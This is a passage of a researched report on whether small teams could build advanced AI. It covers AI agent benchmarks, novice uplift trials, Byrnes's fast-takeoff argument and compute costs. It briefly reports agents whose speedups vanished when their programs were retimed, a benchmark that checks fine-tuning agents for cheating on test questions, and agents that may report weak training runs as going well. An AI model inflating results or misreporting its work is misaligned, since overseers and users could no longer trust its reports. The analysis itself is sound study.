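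METR (July 2026) found agents making this mistake in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, appeared to speed up the training, but the gains disappeared when METR retimed their final programs. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

METR also estimated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the money. Interviews with two of the contest's most prolific contributors suggested that experts need about 16 hours, or very roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. With $3,000 of spending, an agent at the top of that range produces a speedup of about 1.2%, equivalent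 to 20 hours of an expert's work. Beyond that budget, the expert achieves more for the same money.

For a hobbyist, 20 hours of expert work is valuable. The contest is also a hard test, because people had been improving the program for almost two years before METR's agents started on it. A small builder who only wants to make a known recipe work has easier problems to solve. However, METR doesn't know whether the models' developers had trained them on this contest, which would inflate the results.

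Agents can sometimes find faults that people overlook. METR (2026) reviewed the contest's 77 records in April and found four that credited an agent alongside a person. One of these agents, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its own settings for months, which no human contributor had noticed. Silent bugs of this kind can spoil a large training run. The other three agents produced small speed gains of between 0.9% and 1.6%, according to *Aster* (2026). Specialist teams had built all four agents for such work, and they did not disclose how much guidance they gave or how many attempts failed.

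### Agents that fine-tune models

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests something closer to what a small builder would ask an agent to do. The agent gets a base model that has only been pretrained, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours to make the model as good as possible at a given test. It gets no training data or starter code. Ten hours on the chip costs about $30, at $2.95 an hour. Another model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and an agent caught cheating gets only the base model's score.

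*TrainExplorer* (2026) published new results in November. The table shows some of them, averaged over four base models.

| Test | Base models | After training by Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | After training by Grok 4.5 in Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 68.9% | 65.1% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 47.3% | 51.3% |
| Using software tools (BFCL) | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
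| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Weighted average of all seven tests | 7.5% | 32.9% | 23.5% |

These agents can clearly do the whole job of fine-tuning without a skilled person, but it is less clear how much ability they add to the models. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing should score 25%. The base models scored 8.5%, probably because they often gave no usable answer, and after training they scored barely better than guessing. Much of the improvement on this test must therefore come from teaching the models to answer in the right form. Grok's score on tool use is exactly the base models' score, so either its training achieved nothing or it was given that score under the rules for cheating and failed runs.

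### Research without a fixed score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles what it was built for. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, GPUs for experiments, and access to the web. The original researchers then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

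The agents overcame every technical obstacle except one fault in the scaffold, which people had to fix. They read the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The researchers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, and when they failed it concluded that no method of that kind could work, which one researcher called "a huge leap".

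The agents had a copy of the model review their drafts, but the criticism didn't help much. In fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the same flaws as the human experts, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents gave all the complaints about equal weight. They added caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold gave a similar result, although that agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

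Two papers are a small sample. The graders, who had answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The failures are still informative because a small builder would face the same decisions. The Marin team, for example, had to decide whether to continue a run with a spiking loss or change the model. An agent that sticks with a failing approach and adds caveats would give poor advice in that situation, and an inexperienced builder might not notice.

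A builder who only wants to copy a published model needs fewer original ideas, so agents that can handle all the engineering remove much of the difficulty.

### What an expert can do with agents

Jarred Sumner's work on Bun shows how much an expert can get out of the same kind of tool. Bun runs and packages JavaScript code. Sumner started writing it in the programming language Zig in 2021, and in 2026 he used Claude to rewrite it in Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how he ran four groups of 16 agents, each group with its own copy of the code. They translated 535,496 lines in about two days, and every change went through two hostile reviews. Nothing compiled at first, and the agents spent another 12 hours or so fixing about 1,600 errors.

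Sumner designed this process and stepped in when it went wrong. For example, he banned slow commands and divided the work differently when progress was too slow. Willison (2026) calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". Sumner also knew the old program well enough to judge the new one, and he could use the old program's behaviour as a reference for what was correct, which someone training a new model cannot do.

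Few people could have repeated the project at the time. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025, and that he did much of the rewrite with a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public.

### What novices gain

The most detailed evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial in a biology laboratory. The 153 participants, who had almost no laboratory experience, had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off, while the rest had only the internet.

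Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group tended to get further through the steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

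One explanation for the weak effect is that some laboratory work depends on manual skill and on recognizing by eye whether cells are healthy, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This explanation doesn't apply to training an AI model, which requires no manual skill, and a coding agent can do the work instead of explaining it. But Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices couldn't tell when the AI was wrong or think of the right follow-up question. For instance, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. A beginner in machine learning has the same problem when an agent reports that a mediocre training run is going well.

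Novices gained much more in a study done entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. This study is probably a better guide to software work than the laboratory trial, especially because agents have improved greatly since mid-2025. But its tasks were short and had known answers, whereas a novice training a large model would have to supervise an agent for weeks.

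### Whether agents narrow the gap

Agents make it easier for a small builder to reach any fixed target, such as a model like GPT-3. They may also widen the organized labs' lead, because the labs can afford many more agents and run them on better models. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents working at once in September 2026. If each had its own H100 for experiments, the chips alone would cost $88,500 an hour, and the largest small venture would spend its $100 million in 47 days. Many agents don't need their own chip, but experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost in most of METR's speedrun tests.

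Adding agents or chips speeds up research less than proportionally. SkyPilot, a company that sells software for managing rented chips, ran autoresearch on 16 GPUs and reached the same result nine times as fast as it estimated one GPU would, using about 1.8 times as much chip time. Teams that can pay for the extra chips therefore still have an advantage.

Nobody has measured well how much the labs gain from AI assistants. METR cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. In METR's own work, the self-reported gain was about twofold. Anthropic also reported that Mythos led its staff to merge eight times as many lines of code. Both organizations urge caution about the productivity estimates, and METR adds that more code does not mean proportionally more research. In an Anthropic survey of 18 people,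 only four thought that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, even with three months of improvements to its scaffold.

Labs can also keep their best assistants from outsiders. Kirgis and colleagues say Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so they couldn't test the company's strongest model. A small builder can avoid such limits by using an open-weight agent, but the agent will be weaker.

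Better debugging by AI agents would save computation as well as labour. But even if agents halved a small group's spending on failed attempts and preliminary experiments, a model like GPT-3 would still cost the group between $1.4 million and $1.6 million, more than its whole budget.

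## The argument that a cheap, undiscovered algorithm would suffice

A small group that can't afford to train GPT-3 could still build AGI if a much cheaper method exists. Steven Byrnes made this case in his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"*. "Foom" is slang among writers on AI risk for a very fast rise from unimpressive AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Byrnes expects a small group with little hardware to bring this about, with almost no warning. He dreads this outcome and works on how to make such a system safe.

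### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes starts from the observation that people can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without help from any other kind of intelligence. He expects language models will never manage this without people steering them, however much scale, reinforcement learning or scaffolding developers add. He doesn't defend that expectation in the essay, and most of the researchers he is answering reject it.

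People can do such things, so some algorithm can too. Byrnes locates it mainly in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which has about 100 million repeating units. He regards the cortex as a single general learning algorithm that starts out more or less blank. Its design can't be too complicated, because the instructions fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes that also has to specify the rest of the body. Not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet the human brain went on to invent computers and rockets.

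People also learn from far fewer words than language models do. Somebody who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for thirty years takes in about 330 million words. DeepSeek-V3 trained on tens of thousands of times as much text. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will even create one together, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

All this is good evidence that a general learner could run on little compute, but weaker evidence that anyone will find one soon. Even a short design can be very hard to guess. According to Byrnes, dozens of theories about what the cortex's layers do contradict each other, and the simulations based on them are toy models.

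Byrnes expects rapid progress once the method works at all. Language models get a head start by imitating human text, so developers could sell early versions and improve them over years. A brain-like learner would have to build its understanding from scratch, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks most of the work goes into getting the system to do something language models can't, and that few people will take notice before then. He guesses that going from there to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and no more than about two years, so 15 people could do it even at the top of that range.

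### What a lifetime of learning would cost

Byrnes's cost estimates start from the work of Joseph Carlsmith, who investigated the brain's computation for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. The one he trusts most counts signals between neurons:

FLOP/s = synapses × firing rate × operations per signal

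Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the figures. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, matching the brain would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. Another of his methods, scaling up from the retina, gives a range of 10¹² to 10²⁰. He compares making these estimates to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many are enough but not how few a better design could use.

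His central figure is about the theoretical speed of one H100. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

That is three times GPT-3's training computation and a twentieth of GPT-4's. At 40% utilization, it costs about $1.7 million if an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, or $2 million at the late-2026 price of $2.95. The table uses the $2.50 price.

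| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | Thirty years of learning (FLOP) | Cost of one run | H100s to run it at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | $17,000 | 1/40 |
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | $170,000 | 1/4 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | $1.7 million | 2.5 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10²⁵ | $17 million | 25 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | $170 million | 250 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | $1.7 trillion | 2.5 million |

Running as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime costs slightly more than a hobbyist can spend if the brain's computing power is at the low end of Carlsmith's main range, and more than the largest small venture has if it is at the high end.

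Byrnes thinks these figures are too high. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. His main reason is that running an algorithm directly takes much less computation than simulating the device that runs it. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, or very slowly by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. He guesses that, for the brain, running the algorithm directly reduces the computation by a factor of 100, and admits that he doesn't justify the number. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed.

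*Foom & Doom 1* extends the claim to training, which Byrnes expects to take a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. That is 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about $35,000. He imagines researchers using something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks, which would cost $8,400, an amount a hobbyist could afford. But ten H100s do only about 5 × 10²¹ operations in two weeks. Spread over thirty years of experience, that is 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, half the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The hobbyist version of the argument therefore works only if the brain's algorithm takes less computation than Carlsmith's range allows, or if the machine needs less experience than a person. On Carlsmith's central figure, a small venture could afford a successful run, but a small group could not quite afford one.

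Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes. In June 2024 he raised that estimate to at most 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorized at least 9,000 books. A hundred gigabytes would not fit in the memory of any gaming card or an H100, though Byrnes kept his original odds. The engineer Jacob Cannell told him that training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory. The cost might be no higher, since 1,000 H100s would finish 10²⁴ operations in a month for the same $1.7 million. But the builder would need a well-connected cluster, which is much harder to get than a computer in a basement.

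All these calculations assume that the machine learns as efficiently as a person. A brain does about 20 times as much computation in growing from a newborn's to a 20-year-old engineer's as it does in one year of the engineer's work. Byrnes contrasts this with an estimate by the AI risk writer Holden Karnofsky, apparently based on language models, that training might take several hundred million times as much computation as a year of work. At a ratio of 300 million, a system as large as the brain would take about 10³¹ operations to train and cost $16 trillion. Discovering how the brain learns therefore matters much more than knowing exactly how fast it computes.

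### The cost of finding the algorithm

The $1.7 million pays for one successful run of an algorithm that somebody already has. For GPT-3 and its replication, experiments and failures brought the total to about four times the cost of the final run, even though the teams knew roughly what they were building. Karpathy's agent needed about 35 attempts for each improvement to a program that already worked, and 35 full-lifetime runs would cost $61 million.

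Researchers would use shorter trials where they could, but 1% of thirty years is less than four months, and a four-month-old baby gives little sign of what it will be able to do. A three-year trial would be more informative, because most three-year-olds speak in sentences, and it would cost about $170,000. If they spent nothing on salaries, a small group could afford five of these trials and a $100 million venture could afford over 500. OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, about $5 billion, would have paid for nearly 29,000. Small builders are therefore at a hopeless disadvantage if finding the algorithm mostly takes trial and error, but the budget matters far less if it mostly takes insight, which small teams have sometimes had first.

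Evolution may also have done part of the search already. On one view, which Byrnes mostly rejects, the brain's wiring is so finely tuned that a newborn resembles a system trained over millions of lifetimes. The $1.7 million would then cover almost none of the training, and repeating even one million lifetimes would cost $1.7 trillion. Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned some settings and connections, but thinks a small team could find adequate ones by trial and error. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, while DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Evolution therefore can't have passed on anything as detailed as a trained model. This supports Byrnes only in part, because finding even a small amount of information can take an enormous search.

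### Cannell's case that brains are near the limit

Cannell doubts that a dramatically better algorithm exists. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he disputes Yudkowsky's view that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. Cannell estimates that the brain does about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules each. A millionfold improvement would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation, which he puts below the practical minimum for reliable conventional computing. He concludes that nobody can make a brain much more energy-efficient without giving up something such as speed or compactness.

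He makes a similar argument about software. Over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, separate lineages repeatedly developed similar circuits for intelligence. AI researchers then repeated much of that search and also ended up with neural networks. He thinks that if a general design thousands of times more efficient existed, one of these searches would probably have found it.

The energy argument does little to weaken Byrnes's case, because Byrnes only needs a machine that matches the brain, and a builder who rents GPUs can tolerate a large electricity bill. Cannell and Byrnes mainly disagree about how far current models are from the brain. Cannell estimates that a lifetime of human learning would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP on GPUs. GPT-4's training falls within that range, and he calls the model "proto-AGI". If he is right, today's methods are already about as efficient as the brain,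 and no algorithm that needs much less compute remains to be discovered.

Later training runs slightly support Byrnes. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the top of Cannell's range, and it was not AGI. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a language model spends much of its training learning more facts than any person knows. Cannell also says he has found possible improvements worth perhaps a few orders of magnitude, though he thinks AI would need much of that just to become powerful AGI. A thousandfold saving on Grok 4's computation would cut its cost to about $870,000, which a small group could pay. Cannell's position is therefore a stronger argument against a sudden leap far beyond the brain than against cheap AGI.

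### Whether somebody would have found it already

Byrnes argues that a much better AI method could exist even though heavy investment hasn't found one. He points out that there is a $1 million prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and that the lack of a proof doesn't show that every proof must be long. He adds that confusion about how to infer causes from data lasted for decades, until Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework. These examples support his point, but they also suggest that a good idea may stay hidden for a long time. Decades of research and billions of dollars haven't revealed how the cortex works, which is a reason to doubt that the next few years will.

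Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely improve in a sudden leap. He offers a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. Hardly anyone was trying to improve suitcases, so that precedent is weak evidence about AI. The chain reaction is a better precedent because it depended on discoveries in nuclear physics, and Byrnes suggests that a leap in AI may depend on an equivalent discovery about learning that no one has made yet.

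A harder problem for Byrnes is that an unfinished version of the algorithm would presumably beat language models at something useful long before the algorithm was complete. Investors would notice, large companies would join in, and the small group would lose its lead. Byrnes answers that any obstacle that could hold the method back for years after that early success would probably have prevented the success. He challenges critics to name a bottleneck that would let the method impress people but still keep it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work.

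One candidate is a long series of small improvements, each of which takes time to find. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that even language models didn't need one. Apart from the transformer itself and the choice of good settings for it, he estimates that better learning algorithms have cut the cost of training by less than a factor of ten since 2018. He attributes most of the remaining gains to better data and to tuning for particular hardware, which eventually reaches a ceiling. For example, he guesses that the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 breaks down like this:

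6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes says he has never trained a language model and that the history of one method is not strong evidence about the next. He also notes, as Josephson and his colleagues did, that the transformer helps large models most, which weakens his argument. If the next method behaves the same way, its early versions will look ordinary on cheap hardware, and someone testing it at home may discard it.

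### Whether a large lab would get there first

Early versions of a technology are usually wasteful, so the first AGI might need one of the world's largest clusters even if later versions fit on a PC. Byrnes replies in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones. A start-up or university group with a promising algorithm might try to reach human level on the machines it already has.

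That is plausible, but his 75% estimate describes the algorithm three years after people widely know how to build such an AGI, so the first version could be much more expensive. He also lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely one is that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. A thousand times his training estimate would match the computation used for GPT-4 and cost $35 million, which a venture could afford but a small group could not.

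*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts that the leading labs would quickly take over any new method. Labs have little reason to risk resources on one while bigger language models keep improving. If progress stalls, the post expects them to spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, then immediately give the most successful one all the computing power it can use. Byrnes himself expects the decisive work to appear in public papers and code, which the labs can read as easily as anyone else.

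A lab would also gain much more from the discovery than a small group would. On Carlsmith's central figure, a lab with 100,000 H100s could run 40,000 human-speed copies of the system, while a small group that spent its whole $1 million renting H100s for a year could run 18.

Small builders would still get AGI if they came second, however. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups and individuals could train such a system once the method is known and developed. A lab that discovered the method could keep it secret, but he expects that to delay them by months at most.

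The blog post estimates the timing with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives a wait that has lasted *T* years a *t*/(*t* + *T*) chance of ending within the next *t* years. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives an equally important idea a 25% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Byrnes's own guess in 2025 was 5 to 25 years. The rough agreement between the two is little evidence for either, because the only fact about AI that the rule uses is the date of the last breakthrough.

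### Evidence that would favour either side

Several parts of the dispute are testable, at least in principle.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Language models won't reach AGI | Progress stalls while spending on training keeps rising | A model builds a billion-dollar company without human help |
| A brain-like learner would be cheap | A small system learns to talk from about as much experience as a child gets | A working model of the cortex turns out to need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s or more |
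| Current methods are about as efficient as the brain | New designs keep roughly matching the transformer | A new design matches it with a hundredth of the computation |
| The last stage takes little research | A new method goes from toy problems to beating language models within months | Many companies sell gradually improving versions for years |
| Labs would overtake a small discoverer | Labs scale up an outsider's method within months of publication | A small group stays ahead after others know how its method works |

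Language models have improved quickly since Byrnes wrote his essay. The longest time horizon METR had measured for models released by then was about two hours, and by May 2026 it was at least sixteen. That counts against his expectation that language models will fall short of AGI, though a sixteen-hour task is still far smaller than building a company.

The rest of Byrnes's theory is harder to check, because it predicts that a brain-like method will look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous. Cannell treats every year without a sudden takeoff as evidence against one. But Byrnes doubts that the new method will arrive before 2030, so a few more years without a takeoff would fit both views.

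## How small the teams behind past advances were

Byrnes's scenario depends on a few people finding an idea the large labs have missed. Small teams have found important ideas before. The table lists nine of the best-known AI papers from before 2023, with the hardware each mentions.

| Year | Advance | Authors | Institution | Reported hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet (recognizing photographs) | 3 | University of Toronto | Two gaming GPUs for under a week |
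| 2013 | word2vec (representing words as lists of numbers) | 4 | Google | About 140 processor cores for two days |
| 2013 | Deep Q-learning (learning Atari games from the screen) | 7 | DeepMind | None given |
| 2014 | Generative adversarial networks (making images by having two networks compete) | 8 | University of Montreal | None given |
| 2014 | Adam (an algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters) | 2 | Universities of Amsterdam and Toronto | None given |
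| 2015 | Residual networks (shortcuts that make very deep networks trainable) | 4 | Microsoft | Two GPUs for the small tests |
| 2017 | The transformer | 8 | Google and University of Toronto | Eight GPUs for up to 3.5 days |
| 2018 | GPT-1 | 4 | OpenAI | Eight GPUs for a month |
| 2021 | Latent diffusion (cheaper image generation) | 5 | Universities in Munich and Heidelberg, and the start-up Runway | One A100 for the main comparisons |

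No paper on the list has more than eight authors, and a well-funded university group could have afforded any of the hardware the papers report. But the authors also used a great deal that other people had built.

### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network called AlexNet in a yearly contest to recognize what was in photographs. Each entry was allowed five labels per photograph. All five of AlexNet's labels were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house, on two gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each. Training took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would cost about $1 at late-2026 prices.

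AlexNet's training data took far more work to produce than the model itself. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton and Stanford had spent years building. About 49,000 online workers in 167 countries sorted the images. With 60 million parameters, AlexNet would probably have memorized a much smaller collection instead of learning to recognize new pictures.

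The design also came from earlier work. Yann LeCun and his colleagues had trained similar networks to read handwritten digits in 1989. Nvidia had written the software that let scientists run their own calculations on gaming cards. Hinton's group had tried the function Yudkowsky describes, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged, and had found a way to keep large networks from memorizing their data. Krizhevsky's own code made the network fast enough to train on two cards.

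Anyone with $1,000 could have bought the cards and downloaded the photographs, but few people had the skill to use them this well. A few months later, Google paid $44 million for a company that consisted of the three researchers.

### The transformer

The transformer was developed at one of the world's richest companies, but it took little computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) puts the total for training every model in the original transformer paper at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That much computation costs about $80 at late-2026 prices. The team trained all of the models on one machine with eight GPUs, whose combined theoretical speed was less than a tenth of a single H100's.

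That sum leaves out any run that wasn't reported in the paper. One of the eight authors tested "countless model variants", according to a footnote on who did what. Two others rewrote the team's software during the project, which greatly sped up the research. One of those two had worked on the neural network that Google Translate adopted in 2016, so the team knew the older methods well.

Most of the transformer's parts were already public. Three researchers in Montreal and Bremen introduced attention in 2014 as an addition to older translation models. The transformer also used the Adam optimizer, the shortcut connections from residual networks, a normalization method from Hinton's group, and a way of splitting words into pieces from the University of Edinburgh. The training data were public collections of translated sentences. A university group with eight GPUs could have built it first, but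 would have needed several skilled people with time to spend on an idea that might fail.

### What a list of successes leaves out

The table doesn't show how likely a small team is to succeed, because it leaves out the teams that found nothing. Suppose 10,000 small teams and ten large labs look for a major advance, and nine of the small teams and one of the labs find one. Small teams would then account for 90% of the advances, even though each had a 0.09% chance of success and each lab had a 10% chance, over a hundred times higher.

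Contests are one of the few sources that record failed attempts, because the organizers count everyone who enters. The 2025 ARC Prize competition received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, along with 90 papers, and nobody won the grand prize. Even these counts leave out people who gave up before entering.

The selection problem matters most to someone deciding whether to try. It matters less to someone worried that anyone at all will find a cheap route to AGI, because when thousands of teams are looking, one may succeed even if each has only a tiny chance.

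Author counts also leave out computing resources that others provided. Adam has two authors, but they ran some of their experiments on the Dutch national computing network. The paper on generative adversarial networks acknowledges computing resources from two Canadian organizations. word2vec used a system that Google's engineers had already built for spreading training over many machines. The ideas were still original, but a person working alone at home would have had to find substitutes for these resources.

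### Barnett's count of 36 innovations

Barnett avoided picking famous papers by starting from finished models. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and he wanted to know whether limits on computing power would slow AI research. He took Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, along with the earlier versions they grew out of, and listed 36 pretraining innovations that their developers had used. For each one, he did the following:

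1. He found the paper that introduced it.
2. He estimated the FLOP needed to train each model in the paper and added them up. For some innovations, the authors gave him the figures.
3. He worked out the combined theoretical speed of the hardware, where the paper described it.

The table shows seven of the innovations, with the cost of the same computation at late-2026 prices.

| Innovation | Developer and year | FLOP | Cost |
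|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | $80 |
| RMSNorm (keeps numbers inside the model at a steady size) | University of Edinburgh, 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | $280 |
| SwiGLU (an improved part for each layer) | Google, 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | $1,100 |
| FlashAttention (computes attention with less movement of data) | Stanford, 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,300 |
| Chinchilla scaling (how to divide a budget between model size and data) | DeepMind, 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | $215,000 |
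| DeepSeekMoE (many specialized sub-networks) | DeepSeek, 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | $240,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (predicting several tokens at once) | Meta, 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | $790,000 |

Nine of the 36 advances needed almost no computation to develop. Most of these were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, so the developers didn't have to train a model to find out whether it still learned as well. But some needed a large cluster for a short time. Nvidia used hardware about as fast as 480 H100s to develop one method of dividing a model among chips.

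Among the other 27 innovations, the computation used in development grew about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware speed roughly doubled each year for the innovations where Barnett could estimate it. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the dollar cost of the computation nearly doubled each year.

Barnett then examined how many of the innovations their developers could still have made with strictly limited computation. He found that they could have made about half without exceeding the total computation used to train GPT-2, and about half without exceeding the speed of eight H100s. He concluded that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Researchers working under a cap would also try to use less computation, so they might have made more than half.

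Barnett's detailed results are less encouraging for small builders today. By his estimates, 21 of the 36 innovations needed no more computation than GPT-2, but all eight from 2024 needed more. The hardware result is also less certain than it appears, because he could estimate hardware speed for only 23 innovations, and ten of the twelve that used the most computation are missing. If those ten all exceeded the cap, only about 40% of the full list would have been possible under it.

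A hobbyist's $10,000 would pay for the computation reported for 23 of the innovations, and a small group's $1 million would pay for any one of them. But papers rarely report failed experiments, so Barnett treats his figures as a lower bound on what the developers used. Many of the papers also left later researchers to check whether the idea worked in large models. If the trend continues, Barnett expects the typical innovation in 2028 to take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. That much computation would cost $2 million, twice a small group's budget.

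Money was probably not the only obstacle for outsiders. Companies developed 29 of the 36 innovations, and universities developed the other seven. Noam Shazeer wrote the SwiGLU paper alone, but he worked at Google and had helped invent the transformer. The companies' share is inflated, however, because developers tend to cite their own colleagues. For example, five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

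### Gains that grow with scale

Barnett counts a minor adjustment the same as the transformer. If the most valuable ideas help only large models, small teams may be able to develop half the innovations and still miss most of the progress.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, measured this with the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = computation the old method needs / computation the new method needs for the same result

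A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much computation, and a gain below 1 means it needs more. The paper describes the same small-model tests as Josephson, one of its authors, but it lists two models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, while he lists one with 165 million.

| Method | Gain estimated from published results | Gain in the 50-million model | Gain in the 110-million model |
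|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to encode word order) | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| The last two combined with FlashAttention | no estimate | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues take this as a sign that it needs scale, but it did not help at any size they tested. The figure of 0.96 is also doubtful, because the paper records a lower final loss with sparse attention than without it. The methods that supposedly help equally at every scale lost about half of their combined gain in the larger model. These experiments show that the ranking of methods can change with model size, but they are weak evidence of how large the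 gains become.

Their estimate that the transformer made training about 23 times more efficient comes from the original translation results. The smaller version took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and outperformed a system that had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The transformer may have needed scale to show its full value, but it already had a big advantage in a training run that would now cost $7.

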